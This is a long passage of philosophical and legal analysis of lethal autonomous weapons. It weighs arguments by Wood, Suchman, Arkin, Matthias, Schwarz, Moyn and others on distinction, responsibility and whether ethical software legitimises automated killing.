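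Wood's most controversial example is an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians work there, and its importance would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that an officer with only these two options would be obliged to use the drone. Someone might object that the bomb kills the civilians incidentally, while the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood answers that the principle of distinction governs attacks and that only people carry out attacks, so the officer is attacking the command centre with either weapon, and the drone is merely executing a process.

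Wood is right that the drone kills fewer people than the bomb would have, and it would be hard to explain to the surviving cleaners why the officer should have chosen the bomb. But his legal argument depends on treating the building as the only target. A soldier who went from room to room shooting anybody with a long-handled tool could not defend himself by saying that his orders were to attack a building. Wood has to reply that the soldier acts and the drone does not, a claim that also matters for the moral objections.

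In 2012 Sharkey thought robots might acquire some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. If Wood is right about uniforms and raised hands, that forecast was too pessimistic. Better perception would let a robot see a white flag and perhaps, in time, see that a man is too badly hurt to fight. But no sensor can detect some facts, such as whether the driver of an ammunition truck is a soldier or a villager whose family the insurgents are holding. Better perception also would not ensure that the robot used the information properly. The simulated drone that Diller and colleagues tested classified bystanders correctly and still marked the targets beside them.

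### Suchman on applying a rule

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of science and technology at Lancaster University, spent twenty years as a researcher at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto. In April 2016 she briefed experts meeting in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, reasons in four steps:

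1. People who follow a rule need abilities that the rule does not describe, above all the ability to match its conditions to an actual situation.
2. Nobody can specify the situations of combat in advance, partly because enemies work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave.
3. A machine can follow a rule only if its designers specify unambiguously the conditions in which it should act.
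4. So designers cannot translate distinction into code, and weapons that select human targets by themselves cannot comply with it.

Armed forces call the ability to understand a situation situational awareness. To apply the rule against shooting someone who is surrendering, a programmer might define surrender as raising both hands and holding no weapon. That definition excludes a man who raises one hand while his other arm hangs at his side, apparently broken. The programmer can add an exception for broken arms, but then the machine needs a way to tell a broken arm from one that is hiding a grenade. Each exception adds new conditions to apply, and at some point a competent sergeant stops consulting rules and relies on his own judgement of the man in front of him.

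Suchman considers the vagueness of human rules an advantage. An order to protect civilians can work in many villages because the officer who gave it relied on others to interpret it in each one.

Suchman also uses a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas drew in the 1980s, during the debate over the Strategic Defense Initiative, a US plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Software is correct if it meets its specification, and reliable if the specification also suits the conditions in which people use it. Simulations can test correctness, but Suchman argues that only repeated trials in realistic conditions, or experience of the system in use, can establish reliability, and nobody can repeat a war to debug a weapon. Arkin's cemetery demonstration tested correctness, since the team supplied the facts.

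The third step of Suchman's argument has weakened most since 2016. She anticipated the reply that machines could learn what nobody can specify, and answered in a note that learning algorithms still depend on data in specified formats. That answer is weaker now that one model can take in photographs, speech and written orders. The language models that Li and colleagues tested identified many legal constraints that no programmer had coded. But those models were given tidy descriptions of each situation, so a person had already done much of the work Suchman has in mind.

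Arkin's best answer to the responsibility gap was that people can inspect and correct the governor's rules. An engineer who tries to answer Suchman by replacing those rules with learned judgement gives up much of that advantage.

Suchman describes her case as empirical. It concerns what people need in order to apply rules and the lack of progress in giving this to machines. Such evidence can justify banning weapons that do not yet work, but it gives less support to her stronger view that the problem is unsolvable.

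An officer may also be permitted to use a weapon that cannot itself apply distinction. On Wood's account, the weapon does not have to do so if the officer already has, for example by sending it to a place where there are only tanks. Suchman leaves some room for this, because her argument does not cover defensive weapons that respond to unambiguous signals from an uncrewed device that poses an imminent threat. They disagree mainly about how often an officer can know enough beforehand. The officer may well know enough in a desert tank battle, but Suchman's doubts are much more convincing in a city where the fighters wear ordinary clothes.

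### Holding fire in unforeseen situations

The governor is designed to hold fire by default when no obligation covers a situation. This default guards against the problem that Suchman describes only if the software represents the situation as one that the obligations do not cover.

Suppose villagers escape a battle in army trucks that the enemy has abandoned. The software identifies the trucks as an enemy convoy, which its obligations cover, and does not count the people in them as civilians when it estimates the harm. The default never applies, because nothing in the software's description of the scene is unusual.

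Engineers could strengthen the safeguard by making the robot hold fire when a new image differs greatly from the ones used to train the system. The trucks might pass this test too, because they are the kind the system has learned to recognise. A soldier who had never been taught a rule about mattresses might still notice them tied to the roofs and hesitate.

### Autonomy as an arrangement of people and machines

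In *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), Suchman and the technology scholar Jutta Weber trace ideas of machine autonomy from early cybernetics to robots that learn. They argue that military automation results from particular practices, not from an inevitable advance, and that people can and should intervene in those practices.

Suchman told the Geneva meeting that autonomy is best understood as a capacity that particular arrangements of people and technology make possible, not as something a person or machine has alone. The officers who watched the Taliban funeral in 2006 had a drone's camera, a set of orders and plenty of time. With the same camera but only ten seconds to decide, they might have mistaken the rows of men for a parade and attacked.

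On this account, checking that a person approves each strike is not enough. Suchman warns that "human-machine teaming" helps only if designers leave people enough time to judge, and that automation tends to shorten that time. A user of Project Maven who approves 80 targets an hour has 45 seconds for each.

Suchman, in *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, concludes that people need to restore human deliberation to decisions about life and death, precisely because their ability to act is increasingly inseparable from their technologies. This does not by itself rule out autonomous weapons, since a commander who spends a day planning where and when a weapon may operate might deliberate more than a tired operator who approves targets one by one. But it does make it more useful for armies to ask what the human in the loop has the time and information to decide than to ask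 whether there is one.

In *l/legal War*, Suchman (2025) returns to her Geneva testimony and widens her criticism from the legality of autonomous weapons to the ways of framing war that sustain militarism.

### Moral judgement and the right reasons

Even if a robot had perfect information and knew that bombing the convoy would kill four people in a nearby taxi, someone or something would still have to decide whether destroying the convoy was worth four lives. Sharkey calls this the hard proportionality problem. The easy one is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least harm, and the US military already had software for that. If using the software means that a strike near a school kills 50 of its 200 children instead of all of them, that reduction does not show that the strike should go ahead.

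Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that machines cannot be relied on to make moral decisions in war, because nobody can codify moral judgement. Philosophers who distrust moral principles agree that it can't be codified, but so do many who believe in them. John Stuart Mill thought that human affairs are too complicated for rules of conduct without exceptions. If good moral decisions take judgement that no list of rules can capture, and a computer can only follow such a list, the computer will make moral mistakes. A robot could make fewer factual mistakes than soldiers and carry out decisions better, for example by reacting faster, and still be worse at deciding what the facts justify.

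One weakness of the argument is that it assumes a computer can only follow a list of rules. A program trained on the decisions of experienced commanders might reach the same verdicts without anyone having written down the reasons. Such a program would be hard to test, though, because commanders disagree about proportionality and there may be no agreed verdict to compare its own with. The argument also applies less to rules that leave little to judge, such as the ban on attacking a building marked with a red cross, so it is largely not an objection to minimally just AI. And it shows only that machines will make moral mistakes, as soldiers do.

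Purves and colleagues have another argument, which would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. They imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnic group and joins the army when a country populated mainly by that group invades his own. He kills many enemy soldiers out of hatred but never breaks the laws of war. Most people would think there was something wrong with sending him to fight. They would feel similar unease about sending a sociopath who killed only lawful targets but could not see why it mattered whom he killed. The sociopath is the closer comparison, because an autonomous weapon has no motives, good or bad. If right intention matters in killing, that is a reason to object to a weapon that cannot have it.

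Some of this unease may come from a fear that such men will eventually do something terrible. If everyone knows for certain that the sociopath will always obey the law and will spare more civilians than his comrades, it is harder to say what is wrong with sending him. Purves and colleagues think that a lack of right reasons always counts against using autonomous weapons, but that large enough benefits could outweigh it. They accept the odd consequence that a landmine that could recognise and spare civilians would face a moral objection that an ordinary mine does not, because it would choose whom to kill. It might still be the better weapon overall.

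Wood's claim that weapons do not act directly challenges this argument. If a drone only executes a process, it no more needs good reasons than a bullet does, and the reasons that matter are those of the officer who launched it. Sparrow's objection in *Robots and Respect* is vulnerable in the same way, since its strongest form also treats the robot as the killer. The more the officer knew about who would be there, the more fully the officer's reasons seem to cover a death. An officer who sends a drone against a particular bunker has reasons for attacking the people inside, while one who sends it to patrol a province for a month has reasons for the patrol, but hardly for each death.

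### Matthias's criticism of the governor

Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap", thinks the idea of an ethical governor is misleading. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he argues that it hides a clash of interests that did not exist for the steam engine. A mill owner wants a governor on the engine because an engine that runs too fast can wreck the mill. An army that installs an ethical governor limits its own power to attack, and it will sometimes want to carry out an attack the governor would block. Matthias concludes that effective control is impossible under Arkin's proposal. This conclusion seems too strong, since armies do restrain themselves, as the officers did over the cemetery. But the army would control the certainty threshold, the target priorities and the table of acceptable harm, and it could loosen any of them.

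Matthias also objects that a governor corrects deviations from a standard, while morality includes conscience and dissent. A soldier can refuse an order because he thinks the rule behind it is wrong, whereas Arkin's robot can refuse only attacks that break its rules. Few people would want an armed robot that could object to its rules, so this is mainly a reason to keep people in positions where they can see the orders and refuse them.

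The prototype gives some support to his complaint that Arkin confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules, because it stored the cemetery rule as law although officers had described it as an order. He also warns that such experiments could end up regulating battlefield conduct without public scrutiny or democratic control. If an army adopted the prototype's table of acceptable harm, or a similar one, a few engineers would have helped decide how many bystanders that army may kill.

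### A choice that no program can always make correctly

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) base their objection on a theorem about computers. They wanted a case in which one of two choices is clearly right, the machine has all the information and nothing depends on chance, but no program can always find the right choice.

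The theorem concerns the halting problem, which is to work out from a program and its input whether the program will finish or run for ever. No program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose that one could, and call it the checker. Someone could then write another program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would finish when given its own text as input. Contrary runs for ever if the prediction is yes and stops if it is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts it will do. The checker is wrong about Contrary, so it cannot exist.

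In the story that Englert and colleagues tell, an engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch. She may have hidden an instruction that would, after some particular signal, send a train into a group of workers. She hands over the complete code. A robot guard must release her if the code is safe and detain her if it is not. The guard cannot always get this right, for the following reason:

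1. Take any program B and its input, and suppose that someone wants to know whether B ever finishes.
2. Write switch software that runs B for as many steps as there are characters in the signal it receives.
3. If B finishes within that number of steps, the switch software carries out the harmful instruction. Otherwise it stops harmlessly.
4. If B ever finishes, a long enough signal will cause the harm. If B never finishes, no signal will.
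5. A guard that could always tell safe code from harmful code could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The switch software always stops soon after it receives a signal, so a guarantee that it will never hang does not help the guard. In a military version of the scenario, terrorists have tampered with the software of driverless convoys. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the programs that drive them, and must use deadly force if and only if a program is malicious.

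The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on most decisions in war. It concerns a machine that must be right about every possible program, and Englert and colleagues concede that the cases it gets wrong might be rare and contrived. They also make no claim about people. A human guard who worked through the code by a fixed method would face the same limit, and nobody has shown that people have another method that always succeeds. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer a soldier's decision to a machine's.

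A program may also decline to act. This does not help the railway guard, because detaining the engineer until the check is complete could mean detaining an innocent woman forever. But the drone could hold its fire while it tested the convoy's software on one possible signal after another, and attack only if it found one that triggered the harmful instruction. It would then never attack a convoy whose software was safe. It might find the signal too late to save anyone, or search forever, but Arkin required only that the robot never carry out an unethical lethal response.

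The theorem also doesn't prevent an engineer from proving that a particular program is safe. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend that manufacturers supply a specification for their software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. An army could reject any software that came without such a proof. In Parnas's terms, the proof would show that the software was correct, but not that it was reliable.

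Englert and colleagues favour a ban, partly because they fear that a government could excuse a robot's crime as a provably unavoidable exception. This would be a poor excuse, because the government did not have to send the robot.

### Narrow missions, refusal and the human standard

Arkin (2014), in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, treats it as an open question whether robots that lack people's full moral faculties can follow the laws of war as well as soldiers do. He does not claim that robots can match human moral judgement. Limiting the mission can make following the laws easier, because the robot has less to understand.

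John Canning, a US Navy engineer, proposed that machines should target only other machines and that only humans should target people. Sharkey replies that a robot can seldom hit a weapon without hitting the person holding it, and may not recognise a weapon at all. He imagines a little girl being killed because she points her ice cream at a robot. The proposal works much better against a missile approaching a warship.

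A robot given one of Arkin's narrow missions, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper, could still face a wide range of situations. There may be a family in the building, or the sniper may decide to surrender. Limiting where and for how long a weapon can search helps more than limiting its task. Sharkey describes an existing submunition, the BLU-108, whose warheads search for hot objects such as vehicles but cannot distinguish a tank from a bus. An officer can check beforehand whether buses are likely to be in the area because the warheads search only within about 820 feet, whereas a mobile robot can go on searching until it runs out of fuel.

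Engineers can also program a robot to hold fire when it is uncertain, as the governor does, though this would not have saved the villagers in the army trucks. Holding fire also has a military disadvantage, because a robot that did so whenever it was in doubt might hardly ever shoot in a town. A frustrated commander could then lower the certainty it required. Enemies who learned what made the robot hold fire would reproduce those conditions.

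Pointing out that humans also make errors is a good reply to doubts about recognition and codified judgement, because both doubts concern mistakes. Wood points out that soldiers can't tell irregular fighters from civilians either when the fighters are not fighting. The comparison does not remove the objection that a machine kills without reasons, though saving enough lives might outweigh it. The comparison also requires measuring the robot's errors in conditions close to real war, which Suchman thinks is impossible for complex weapons.

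Sharkey wants autonomous targeting banned, but he sees some value in Arkin's research. He thinks it could reduce civilian casualties if Arkin presented the rules as safety constraints on armed robots and stopped describing the robots as humane.

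## The objection that engineering ethics legitimises automated killing

Some critics think that software for obeying the laws of war makes automated killing look respectable. They would still have objected to Arkin's research if he had called his rules safety constraints, as Sharkey wanted. This legitimation objection applies even if the software works, because a governor that worked well might do more to make automated killing acceptable than one that kept breaking down.

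At a parliamentary hearing on armed robots, a member might ask whether a machine should ever decide to kill someone, and the defence minister might reply that the robot checks every shot against the laws of war. This does not answer the question, though it may be true and the members have good reason to want to know it. If they spend the rest of the hearing on how well the checks work, the minister never has to defend the decision to automate.

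### The argument and its premises

Critics rarely set out the whole objection. It combines claims of different kinds, which need different kinds of support:

| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The research treats the wrongs of war as rule-breaking by individuals | Interpretive | Researchers who also deal with bad orders and bad policies |
| This turns the question of whether to automate killing into how to do it well | Partly interpretive, partly empirical | Debates in which people discuss the rules and still ask whether to automate |
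| Institutions use the research to justify programmes that would otherwise meet more resistance | Empirical | Programmes that would have gone ahead just as easily without it |
| Those programmes are unjustified on other grounds | Moral | A sound argument that automated killing is permissible |

If all four are true, the research contributes to a wrong, but it may still be justified, just as evening classes in locksmithing may be justified even though they probably contribute to a few burglaries. Critics who want the research to stop also need to show that its contribution is large or foreseeable enough to outweigh whatever good it does.

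The claim about institutions can be true even if nobody planned the effect. The Broker's *Autonomous killer robots and ethics* presents the US Army's funding of Arkin as an attempt to accommodate opposition. The small grant and the lack of feedback afterwards make that motive doubtful, but a ministry can still benefit from research it barely funded.

Campaigners believe there is public resistance to automated killing. According to *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, almost everyone who considered the idea of machines deciding to kill found it abhorrent, and this repugnance could be the "engine" of a global movement. If people object to a machine making the decision at all, telling them that it obeys the law might calm them without answering their objection.

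A rival explanation is that military robots became acceptable gradually. In an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), the philosopher Peter Asaro said that they "snuck up on us" partly because many were only small technical steps beyond weapons that people already accepted. An army that moves from a homing missile to a drone that searches for radars, and then to one that searches for tanks, may never need an ethical governor to reassure anyone. Only evidence about what changes people's minds can show which explanation is right.

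### Civilian deaths as problems of organisation

In *Mors ex Machina*, Bloomfield and Vurdubakis, who study organisations, say Arkin's project resembles corporate ethics, where managers often blame misconduct on a few bad employees and respond with more monitoring and training. US soldiers went into Iraq carrying cards printed with their rules of engagement, and the Army's survey found that many did not follow them. On this view, the fault lies with the soldiers, not the rules. Instead of monitoring or training the soldiers more, Arkin would replace them with robots. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis compare his robot to a knight in Italo Calvino's fiction, an empty suit of armour that follows the code of chivalry exactly.

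They connect this with the idea of humanitarian war. After the Cold War, Western governments increasingly described their wars as protecting human rights, as in Kosovo and Libya. A government that fights to protect people is in an awkward position when it kills them, so it relies on a contrast between terrorists, who kill civilians on purpose, and its own forces, who kill them only by accident.

That contrast is harder to maintain as deaths increase. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis cite a study of US drone strikes in Pakistan which found five or six deaths for each senior target in 2002–04 and 147 in 2009–10. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the ratio would also rise if the United States had begun to attack more junior fighters. But a government facing such figures has an obvious interest in treating civilian deaths as a fault in its procedures that engineers and managers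 can correct. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis compare this with the way economists treat pollution, as an unfortunate side effect of production that better organisation could reduce.

Bloomfield and Vurdubakis call the ethical robot an "architecture of disposal", a phrase from organisation theory for the ways an organisation gets rid of what does not fit. Arkin's governor discards unethical lethal responses. They think that drawing a sharp line between ethical and unethical responses also disposes of the grey areas, and of the suspicion that humanitarian war is self-contradictory. The deaths of the people in the taxi beside the convoy, for example, end up on the ethical side of the line.

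They think the disposal is never complete. Arkin removed emotion from the soldier's job, then put back a number called "guilt". He also relied on future progress to solve the problem of recognising combatants. They strongly doubt that the robot would work, but think it matters mainly as an ideal that expresses the wish for war without crimes. They cite the philosopher Judith Butler, who thinks that wish is a fantasy because destruction can never be fully controlled.

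This criticism describes the governor's limits well. The governor acts at the moment of firing, when someone has already chosen the war, the kill zone and the priority of each target, and it cannot review those choices. The criticism is less fair to Arkin's own view of why wars go wrong, since he also blames bad orders and policies. An engineer can work on one cause without denying the others.

Critics could reply that governments will pay for ethical controls in military robots without tightening the legal limits on their use. That may be true, but it is a prediction about governments, and a close reading of Arkin's diagrams cannot support it. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis write that the US military took his work "very seriously indeed", though the size of the grant suggests otherwise.

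Critics have better evidence that the question of whether to automate killing can turn into the question of how to do it. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that it was only a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors. It said this would be "entirely legal", provided the controlling system appropriately assessed the principles of the laws of war and satisfied the rules of engagement. The ministry thus made permission depend on software like Arkin's, and an engineer who built it would remove the only obstacle the passage mentions.

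Yet the same ministry document asked whether there was still time for debate, or whether Britain had already begun an "incremental and involuntary journey" towards something like the *Terminator* films, which suggests the ministry had not forgotten the larger question. An article published by NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, also kept that question open. It granted that if autonomous weapons were inherently evil, the US government's only moral course would be to work for an international ban. It also took seriously the claim that such weapons are typically more precise, and concluded that nobody really knows whether they are inherently evil. Discussing how to use a weapon well may crowd out the question of whether to use it, but these two documents show that it doesn't have to.

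### Flattering words and flattering comparisons

Part of the objection concerns vocabulary. *Robotic Warfare, Human Rights & the Rhetorics of Ethical Machines* (Weber, 2009) examines the language of the field. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", names that programmers give to parts of a program after the mental abilities they hope it will have. Arkin's "guilt" variable is an obvious example. The name may not mislead a programmer who can read the code, but it might mislead a minister who hears that the robot feels guilt.

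If the problem is the wording, however, it is easy to fix. A researcher could describe the same software to two groups of people, as an "ethical governor" to one and a "target filter" to the other, and compare how many in each group approve of using it. If the whole difference in approval came from the name, engineers could change the name and continue the research.

The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou raises an objection that renaming would not answer. His book *A Theory of the Drone*, published in French in 2013 and in English in 2015, is mainly about remotely piloted drones. Institute of Network Cultures' *That Others May Die* (2018) summarises his view that combat turns into slaughter or hunting when only one side is in danger. Chamayou argues that defenders of the drone made it look humanitarian by treating the missile's precision as accuracy in choosing whom to kill. He points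 out that a guillotine's blade is very precise, but this does not help a court tell the guilty from the innocent. He calls the result "necroethics", a doctrine concerned with how to kill well and no longer with whether to kill.

Chamayou also objects to comparing drone strikes with the carpet-bombing of a city, which makes them look humane. A government without drones would seldom have bombed a city to kill one man. It might have sent troops to arrest him, or left him alone. Arkin's comparison of robots with soldiers is fairer, but it also leaves out operations that an army would not have risked soldiers on.

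The point about precision applies less to Arkin, who wants the robot to tell combatants from civilians and does not claim that a more precise missile would do this. But the governor takes its list of lawful targets from somebody else. It might block an attack on a man because he is standing in a cemetery, but it would not check whether the intelligence officer who listed him had mistaken him for someone else.

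The history of the guillotine shows why this objection is hard to assess. In 1789 Joseph-Ignace Guillotin, a doctor and reformer, proposed that France execute all condemned people by the same quick mechanism, in place of methods that could be slow and agonising. Within five years the revolutionary government had used the machine to kill thousands. Guillotin's reform probably spared many people pain, and may have made some executions more acceptable to the people who ordered them. But the revolutionaries also drowned prisoners at Nantes and shot them in groups at Lyon, so they were plainly willing to kill on a large scale without the guillotine. To judge whether it made mass execution easier, historians would need to know what the government would have done without it. Critics of machine ethics face the same difficulty, because they would need to know how armies would use robots if no one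 had worked on making them ethical.

### Schwarz on ethics as calculation

In the chapter *Engineering Moral Failure* (2025), Schwarz criticises philosophers who defend autonomous weapons. She thinks that the early moral objections have moved to the margins, and that researchers and ministries now mostly discuss technical fixes and lists of principles. In her view, some philosophers have contributed to this shift by reasoning as the software does. They break a moral problem into variables, weight each one and work out what anyone in that situation ought to do. In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), she writes that ethics gradually lost status as computational reasoning spread through human affairs. According to *The ethics of violent technologies*, Queen Mary University of London's account of her book *Death Machines*, debates about whether killer robots could kill more ethically than people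 often confuse efficiency with morality, and legality with ethics.

Her main examples are Riesen's argument that autonomous weapons protect soldiers from moral risk and Cappuccio and colleagues' argument that they prevent moral injury. In both, Schwarz says, the philosopher's concern shifts from the killing to its effect on the person who kills.

That criticism is fair, at least of an argument in which the dead appear mainly as a cause of someone else's distress. Schwarz's objection that Riesen states his principle as an if-then rule, like a line of code, is weaker. Almost any moral argument can take that form, including hers: if only beings who are themselves vulnerable can understand what killing means, then nobody should leave the decision to a machine. An argument should be judged by whether it leaves out something important, and Riesen's conditional wording does not show that his does.

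Arkin's whole case rests on how many civilians die, so the charge that the victims have disappeared also fits him poorly. Schwarz's worry applies better to the table of acceptable harm in Arkin's prototype, because an operator who sees only the software's output may easily forget that somebody made a moral decision.

Schwarz has her own account of what a machine lacks. Following the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, she holds that taking responsibility involves seeing oneself as a fair target of other people's blame and resentment. She adds that people can make moral demands on each other because they are all vulnerable and know it. She also draws on Thomas Beschorner and Florian Krause, who think that human decisions differ from algorithmic ones because people imagine futures that may never happen, can decide something unexpected, and expect others to judge them for what they decide.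 An officer may lie awake wondering how he would explain a strike to the dead man's family, and the governor does nothing equivalent.

But human relationships also include contempt. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis recount a conversation between the writer Pamela McCorduck and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who thought that machines without empathy should never be judges or therapists. McCorduck replied that she would rather take her chances "with an impartial computer", and she thought many women and members of minorities would agree. A driver at a checkpoint whose guards despise her people might well feel the same. But that choice depends on the computer being impartial, and the guards' own army would have set it up.

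A Defense One article (2015) calls it a category mistake to hold a weapon to a standard based on moral respect, since nobody requires a bullet or a guided missile to be considerate before it hits someone. If war does need moral reflection, the article suggests, designers and commanders could supply it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly argues that long-range artillery, strategic bombing and precision weapons all increased the distance between those who use force and those who suffer from it, and that AI speeds this up without fundamentally changing the moral structure that governs force.

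These replies show that people can remain responsible for what autonomous weapons do, but not that they will behave as if they are. A gunner's moral position may be the same at one mile as at ten, but he may find it much easier to fire when he cannot see anyone. Schwarz is mostly worried about this change in behaviour.

### Spreading responsibility among people and machines

Schwarz disagrees with two philosophers who would welcome sharing responsibility more widely. Duncan MacIntosh thinks a commander should not have to bear the whole "cost of conscience" for a terrible decision. If it is right to attack but somebody has to choose exactly whom to kill and when, MacIntosh would let a machine choose, provided it can draw the right moral distinctions, because it has no conscience to be damaged. He also says machines can "randomize and democratize violence", which presumably means they could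 pick among equally legitimate targets without favouritism, as a lottery would.

Some firing squads used to load one rifle with a blank for much the same reason. Each man could believe he had not killed the prisoner, and the prisoner was no worse off. If the execution was justified, it is hard to see why the soldiers should suffer more than necessary. But the blank did not justify the execution or reduce the responsibility of the judge who passed the sentence. MacIntosh's proposal is likewise reasonable if some person has already taken responsibility for the attack as a whole. It would be much less reasonable if the officer who ordered the attack also used the machine to ease his conscience about whether to attack at all. Schwarz replies that the weight of killing ought to prompt restraint, and that MacIntosh treats it as an obstacle to overcome.

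Jai Galliott, who also worked on minimally just AI, would divide responsibility for a military robot's actions among the programmer, the engineer, the manufacturer and the commander, because many people contribute to what a weapon does. Similarly, when an airliner crashes because of a design flaw, a missed inspection and a pilot's error, investigators do not look for one person to take all the blame. Galliott would include the machine too, since he thinks agency is a continuum and that military robots fall just short of full moral agency. His approach is openly pragmatic, aiming to allocate responsibility in a way that leads to good outcomes.

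Schwarz agrees that these systems are complex, but she does not think that accepting responsibility for a faulty algorithm is the same as accepting it for a death. She quotes Hannah Arendt's remark that "where all are guilty, nobody is". That is a good answer to a general who says that the whole organisation regrets the incident. It works less well against a scheme that names in advance who is answerable for what, such as one officer for the target list and one engineer for the recognition tests. But if a machine cannot suffer punishment, as Sparrow argued, then nobody bears the share of blame assigned to it. Galliott could remove the machine from his scheme and keep most of the rest.

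Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller offer another way of dividing responsibility, which Riesen adopts. They borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, the limits within which a weapon should work as intended. If the weapon goes wrong within those limits, the regulator or the engineer may be responsible, and if an army uses it outside them, the army is responsible. Some failures will fit neither case, and Riesen thinks the weapons' benefits justify leaving no one to blame for those. Relatives of the dead might disagree, but it is better for a regulator to try to limit this gap in responsibility beforehand than for people to discover it after a massacre.

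Schwarz's own example of diffused responsibility is civilian. In 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The system's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and had built in a delay before emergency braking to make the ride more comfortable. The safety driver, who was not watching the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no criminal charge. Schwarz concludes that nobody ended up taking responsibility, but the safety driver was held legally responsible even though she had the least control over how the car worked. Galliott's scheme would have given some of the blame to the designers, so the case partly supports him.

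Schwarz ends the chapter with the term "agency laundering", which she takes from Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham. It means obscuring one's own moral responsibility by making a technical system part of one's decision-making. People who do this remain responsible. She also cites the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's description of officials who arrange their work so that they can always plead ignorance or lack of control. He thought they were jointly responsible for having become that kind of person.

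An army could use an ethical governor to launder its decisions. An officer who says "the system approved the strike", for example, leaves out who gave the convoy a priority of 2. But the responsibility advisor's record of what the operator accepted would make laundering harder, and a second record of who set each target's priority and each limit on harm would help more. If agency laundering is the danger, that is a reason for engineers to design such records and for armies to publish them, but only a weak reason to abandon machine ethics.

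### The same argument against the laws of war

The legitimation objection may also count against the laws of war. Those laws, too, treat many wrongs as breaches of rules by particular soldiers and commanders. They govern how to fight a war, and apply equally to those who should never have started it. Governments regularly point out that their attacks are lawful, including some attacks in wars that nothing could justify. By the objection's reasoning, the people who drafted the Geneva Conventions contributed to a wrong. Few critics of military robots want to say that, and many appeal to the laws of war when arguing for a ban.

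The historian and legal scholar Samuel Moyn comes close to accepting the parallel. In *Humane* (2021) he argues that the United States has fought its recent wars with more care for the law than its earlier ones, and that this has made them easier to continue without end. After 2001, he says, lawyers and activists worked hard to stop torture and abusive detention but did too little to question whether the wars should go on. President Obama renounced the worst practices but greatly expanded the use of drones. Moyn takes an early version of the worry from Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, in which Prince Andrei says armies should take no prisoners, because if people knew war would be that terrible, they would fight only when it was worth dying for.

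History counts against Prince Andrei's argument. Europeans fought the Thirty Years War long before the first Geneva Convention, and they kept fighting for three decades despite the horrors. Moyn's narrower and more plausible claim concerns a rich democracy whose voters dislike atrocities but hardly notice a distant war in which few of their own soldiers die. He wants people who work to make war humane to work for peace as well, and he does not recommend making war more brutal.

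One good answer that critics of machine ethics have to the comparison is that the laws of war restrain soldiers who would be fighting anyway, whereas the governor would help to permit something new. The British document of 2011, for example, made legal assessment by software a condition of letting the aircraft fire by itself. This answer is strongest for weapons that an army would not deploy without such software. It has little force for the Harpy, which armies acquired without any ethical governor.

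Another answer is that the laws of war are public, and states negotiated them knowing that the rules would protect their own people too. An army, however, could set a governor's limits in secret, and those limits would affect only the other side's civilians. This is a serious difference, though a government could reduce it by publishing the limits.

The rules of conduct are also part of a larger body of law. The United Nations Charter restricts when states may use force, and separate treaties ban some weapons, such as biological ones. A lawyer who advises on proportionality can therefore point to other lawyers who deal with aggression. Autonomous weapons have no comparable treaty yet, so people who want the larger question answered have less to rely on. But this gap is a reason to negotiate a treaty, and having a governor does not prevent negotiations.

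The comparison therefore seriously weakens the objection in its simplest form. If restraining a practice were wrong whenever it made the practice more acceptable, it would have been wrong to protect prisoners of war. The objection has to depend on how much more acceptable the research makes automated killing, what people do as a result, and whether the research makes anyone safer.

### When acceptance is deserved

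A successful trial makes a vaccine more acceptable, and nobody blames the researchers for that. If autonomous weapons spared civilians and nothing else was wrong with them, they would deserve public acceptance just as much. Arkin could agree that his research legitimises such weapons and regard this as one of its benefits.

Critics can answer that the benefit is not real, or not real yet. The governor has worked only in simulations where the team gave it correct information. A minister who used those simulations to reassure parliament would be claiming more than they showed. That would be wrong even if autonomous weapons later turned out to work very well, just as it is wrong to sell a drug before its trial. But the fault would be the minister's exaggeration, and further research might be the best way to correct it.

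Critics can instead answer that something else is wrong with the weapons. In another interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence volume, Sparrow said he had counted at least 23 ethical issues with robotic weapons, and he thought the most important was what Paul Kahn, a legal philosopher at Yale, calls riskless warfare. Sparrow said that footage from drones looks a lot like "shooting fish in a barrel". Kahn argues that soldiers may kill each other because each is a danger to the other, so a side that faces no danger loses that justification. If he is right, the governor cannot restore it, because the robot's owner is just as safe when the robot obeys the law. However, the argument is not specific to autonomy, since it applies equally to the crew of a remotely piloted drone and perhaps to anyone who fires a cruise missile.

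This makes the legitimation objection an odd argument to use in public. People who already believe automated killing is wrong do not need it, and it gives everyone else no reason to change their minds. Its proper audience is the much smaller group of engineers who dislike autonomous weapons, expect armies to build them anyway, and work on ethical software in the hope of limiting the damage. These engineers may think their work can only help, and the objection gives them a reason to doubt that.

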